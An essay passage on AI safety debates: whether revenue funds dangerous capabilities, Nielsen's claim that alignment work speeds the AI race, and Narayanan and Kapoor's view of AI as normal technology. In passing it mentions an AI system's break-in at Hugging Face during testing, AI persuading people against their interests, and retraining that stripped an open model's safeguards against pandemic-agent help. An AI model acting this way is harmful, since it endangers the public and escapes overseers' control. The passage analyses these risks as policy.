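According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company says that otherwise it will lose to its rivals. If so, people who pay to use Claude for bookkeeping are helping to fund one of the capabilities that Anthropic's safety policy is meant to guard against.

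These figures are good evidence that sales contribute to the development of more dangerous models, but they don't show how large the effect is. The computing costs cover more than answering customers' requests, and the published totals don't list training separately. Without customers, a government or a rich investor might have paid for the same research. Some of the revenue also pays for work on safety.

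Sales figures also can't be used to tell what a model can do. A company could earn billions from a model that is very bad at hacking, and a regulator would still have to test the model to learn that. The company could also remove the hacking skill from everything it sells and use the profits to train an unreleased model that has it. Usefulness and danger can therefore be separable within one model even when its sales pay for the dangerous abilities of the next.

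### When good behaviour helps to sell AI

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that some safety research is counterproductive because it also increases sales. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones those people prefer. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but this technique made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success then helped start a very expensive race to build superintelligence.

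For Nielsen, the basic danger is the power that advanced AI confers, whether people or runaway machines use it. A deep understanding of nature serves good and bad ends alike. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some technology may be destructive enough to end civilisation and cheap enough for many people to make. Nielsen calls this a "recipe for ruin". If one exists, superintelligent AI could find it much sooner than people would, and the argument then runs as follows:

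1. Alignment research makes AI acceptable to customers and governments.
2. Their acceptance brings in money, which speeds up the development of more powerful AI.
3. Armies, criminals and idealists build or retrain their own versions, with different limits or none.
4. Defences against the new technologies earn companies less money, so they fall behind.

The third step is consistent with the retraining experiments on safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

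Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers should improve safety relative to general ability, but this rule also wouldn't address Nielsen's concern. Training a model to be polite might not make it better at mathematics, so it could count as a clean gain in safety under the rule. But it could still increase sales, and correlations between benchmarks wouldn't reveal that.

The ChatGPT story is plausible, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the technique. Companies had strong reasons to make their chatbots presentable and might soon have found another way to do it. If so, the technique brought the race forward by only a few months. And if researchers abandoned alignment, companies would still build models, and those models would be more likely to turn against people.

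Nielsen doesn't propose abandoning alignment research. Nielsen writes that a swimmer with weak arms needs stronger ones, but one who trains only the arms will eventually swim worse. Whether a piece of alignment research helps depends on how much control it gains and how much it speeds up AI, and Nielsen estimates neither. The argument also depends on a recipe for ruin, and Nielsen acknowledges that nobody yet knows of one. The overall verdict is less useful than Nielsen's practical test, which is whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens government and defences elsewhere.

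### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor also want stronger defences outside AI companies, but they don't expect AI to become an overwhelming power. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it is comparable to electricity or the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says the word "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they think people can keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power. An organisation can give an agent only the permissions it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic stops.

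Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known claim is the title of their 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Someone might ask a model for a friendly email about an urgent deadline, with a link at the end. The link could lead to a timesheet or to a page that steals passwords, and the request doesn't show which. To avoid ever helping with such a scam, a model would have to refuse to write emails. Spam filters and browser warnings work better because they can check the link. To guard against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders of synthetic DNA.

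They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule in favor of either is unhelpful.

The evidence on dangerous capabilities supports this middle position. The email example works because nearly every model can write an email. Few can take over a well-protected network, and a model that can't is safe in that respect no matter who uses it. Filtering worked fairly well for hazardous biology, but most of the model's hacking skill remained after Moonshot tried to remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on other defences in that situation.

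In their 2026 follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan say that slow adoption protects jobs but does not protect against misuse. A hospital may take years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can start using it right away. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They think restrictions on powerful models would help for only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best closed ones. They compare this to the internet worms that once caused billions of dollars of damage, where the defence came from better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than from limits on who could own a computer.

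They also admit that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little about it. This makes their position less comforting than the word "normal" suggests, because the defences society could build can't protect anyone until it builds them.

Two of their other claims have come to look more doubtful since 2025. One is their prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 persuasion experiments make this look less likely, though they didn't refute it, because they measured only opinions and small donations.

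They also argued that a badly behaved system would fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The Hugging Face break-in counts against this because it happened during testing, which was supposed to be the low-stakes setting.

Much of the remaining dispute is about speed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each main claim made by people who expect superintelligence soon combines a view about where AI is heading with one about how fast and how far it will go. Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about the distant future but right about the next ten years, which might be long enough to build the defences they want.

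### Measuring society as well as models

Both camps have reason to think that testing a model isn't enough to determine the risk. Two countries could use the same model, with the same test scores, but face different risks. In one, hospitals repair their software within days, laboratories screen DNA orders, and officials decide who gets benefits. In the other, none of this is true. The second country is in more danger from attackers, and its people have less say in how the state treats them.

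Kulveit and colleagues would therefore track AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how complicated laws have become. Narayanan and Kapoor would track how many hours people spend using AI, and whether it helps attackers or defenders more in each field. They still want experts to attack models and try to misuse them, because this gives early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

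The two camps' remedies can work against each other. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to support human work, though they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality and the erosion of democracy, but they think these are unlikely to be existential risks, and they often favour making powerful AI more widely available so that no one group controls it. Wider access would help a hospital both find flaws in its software and replace its staff.
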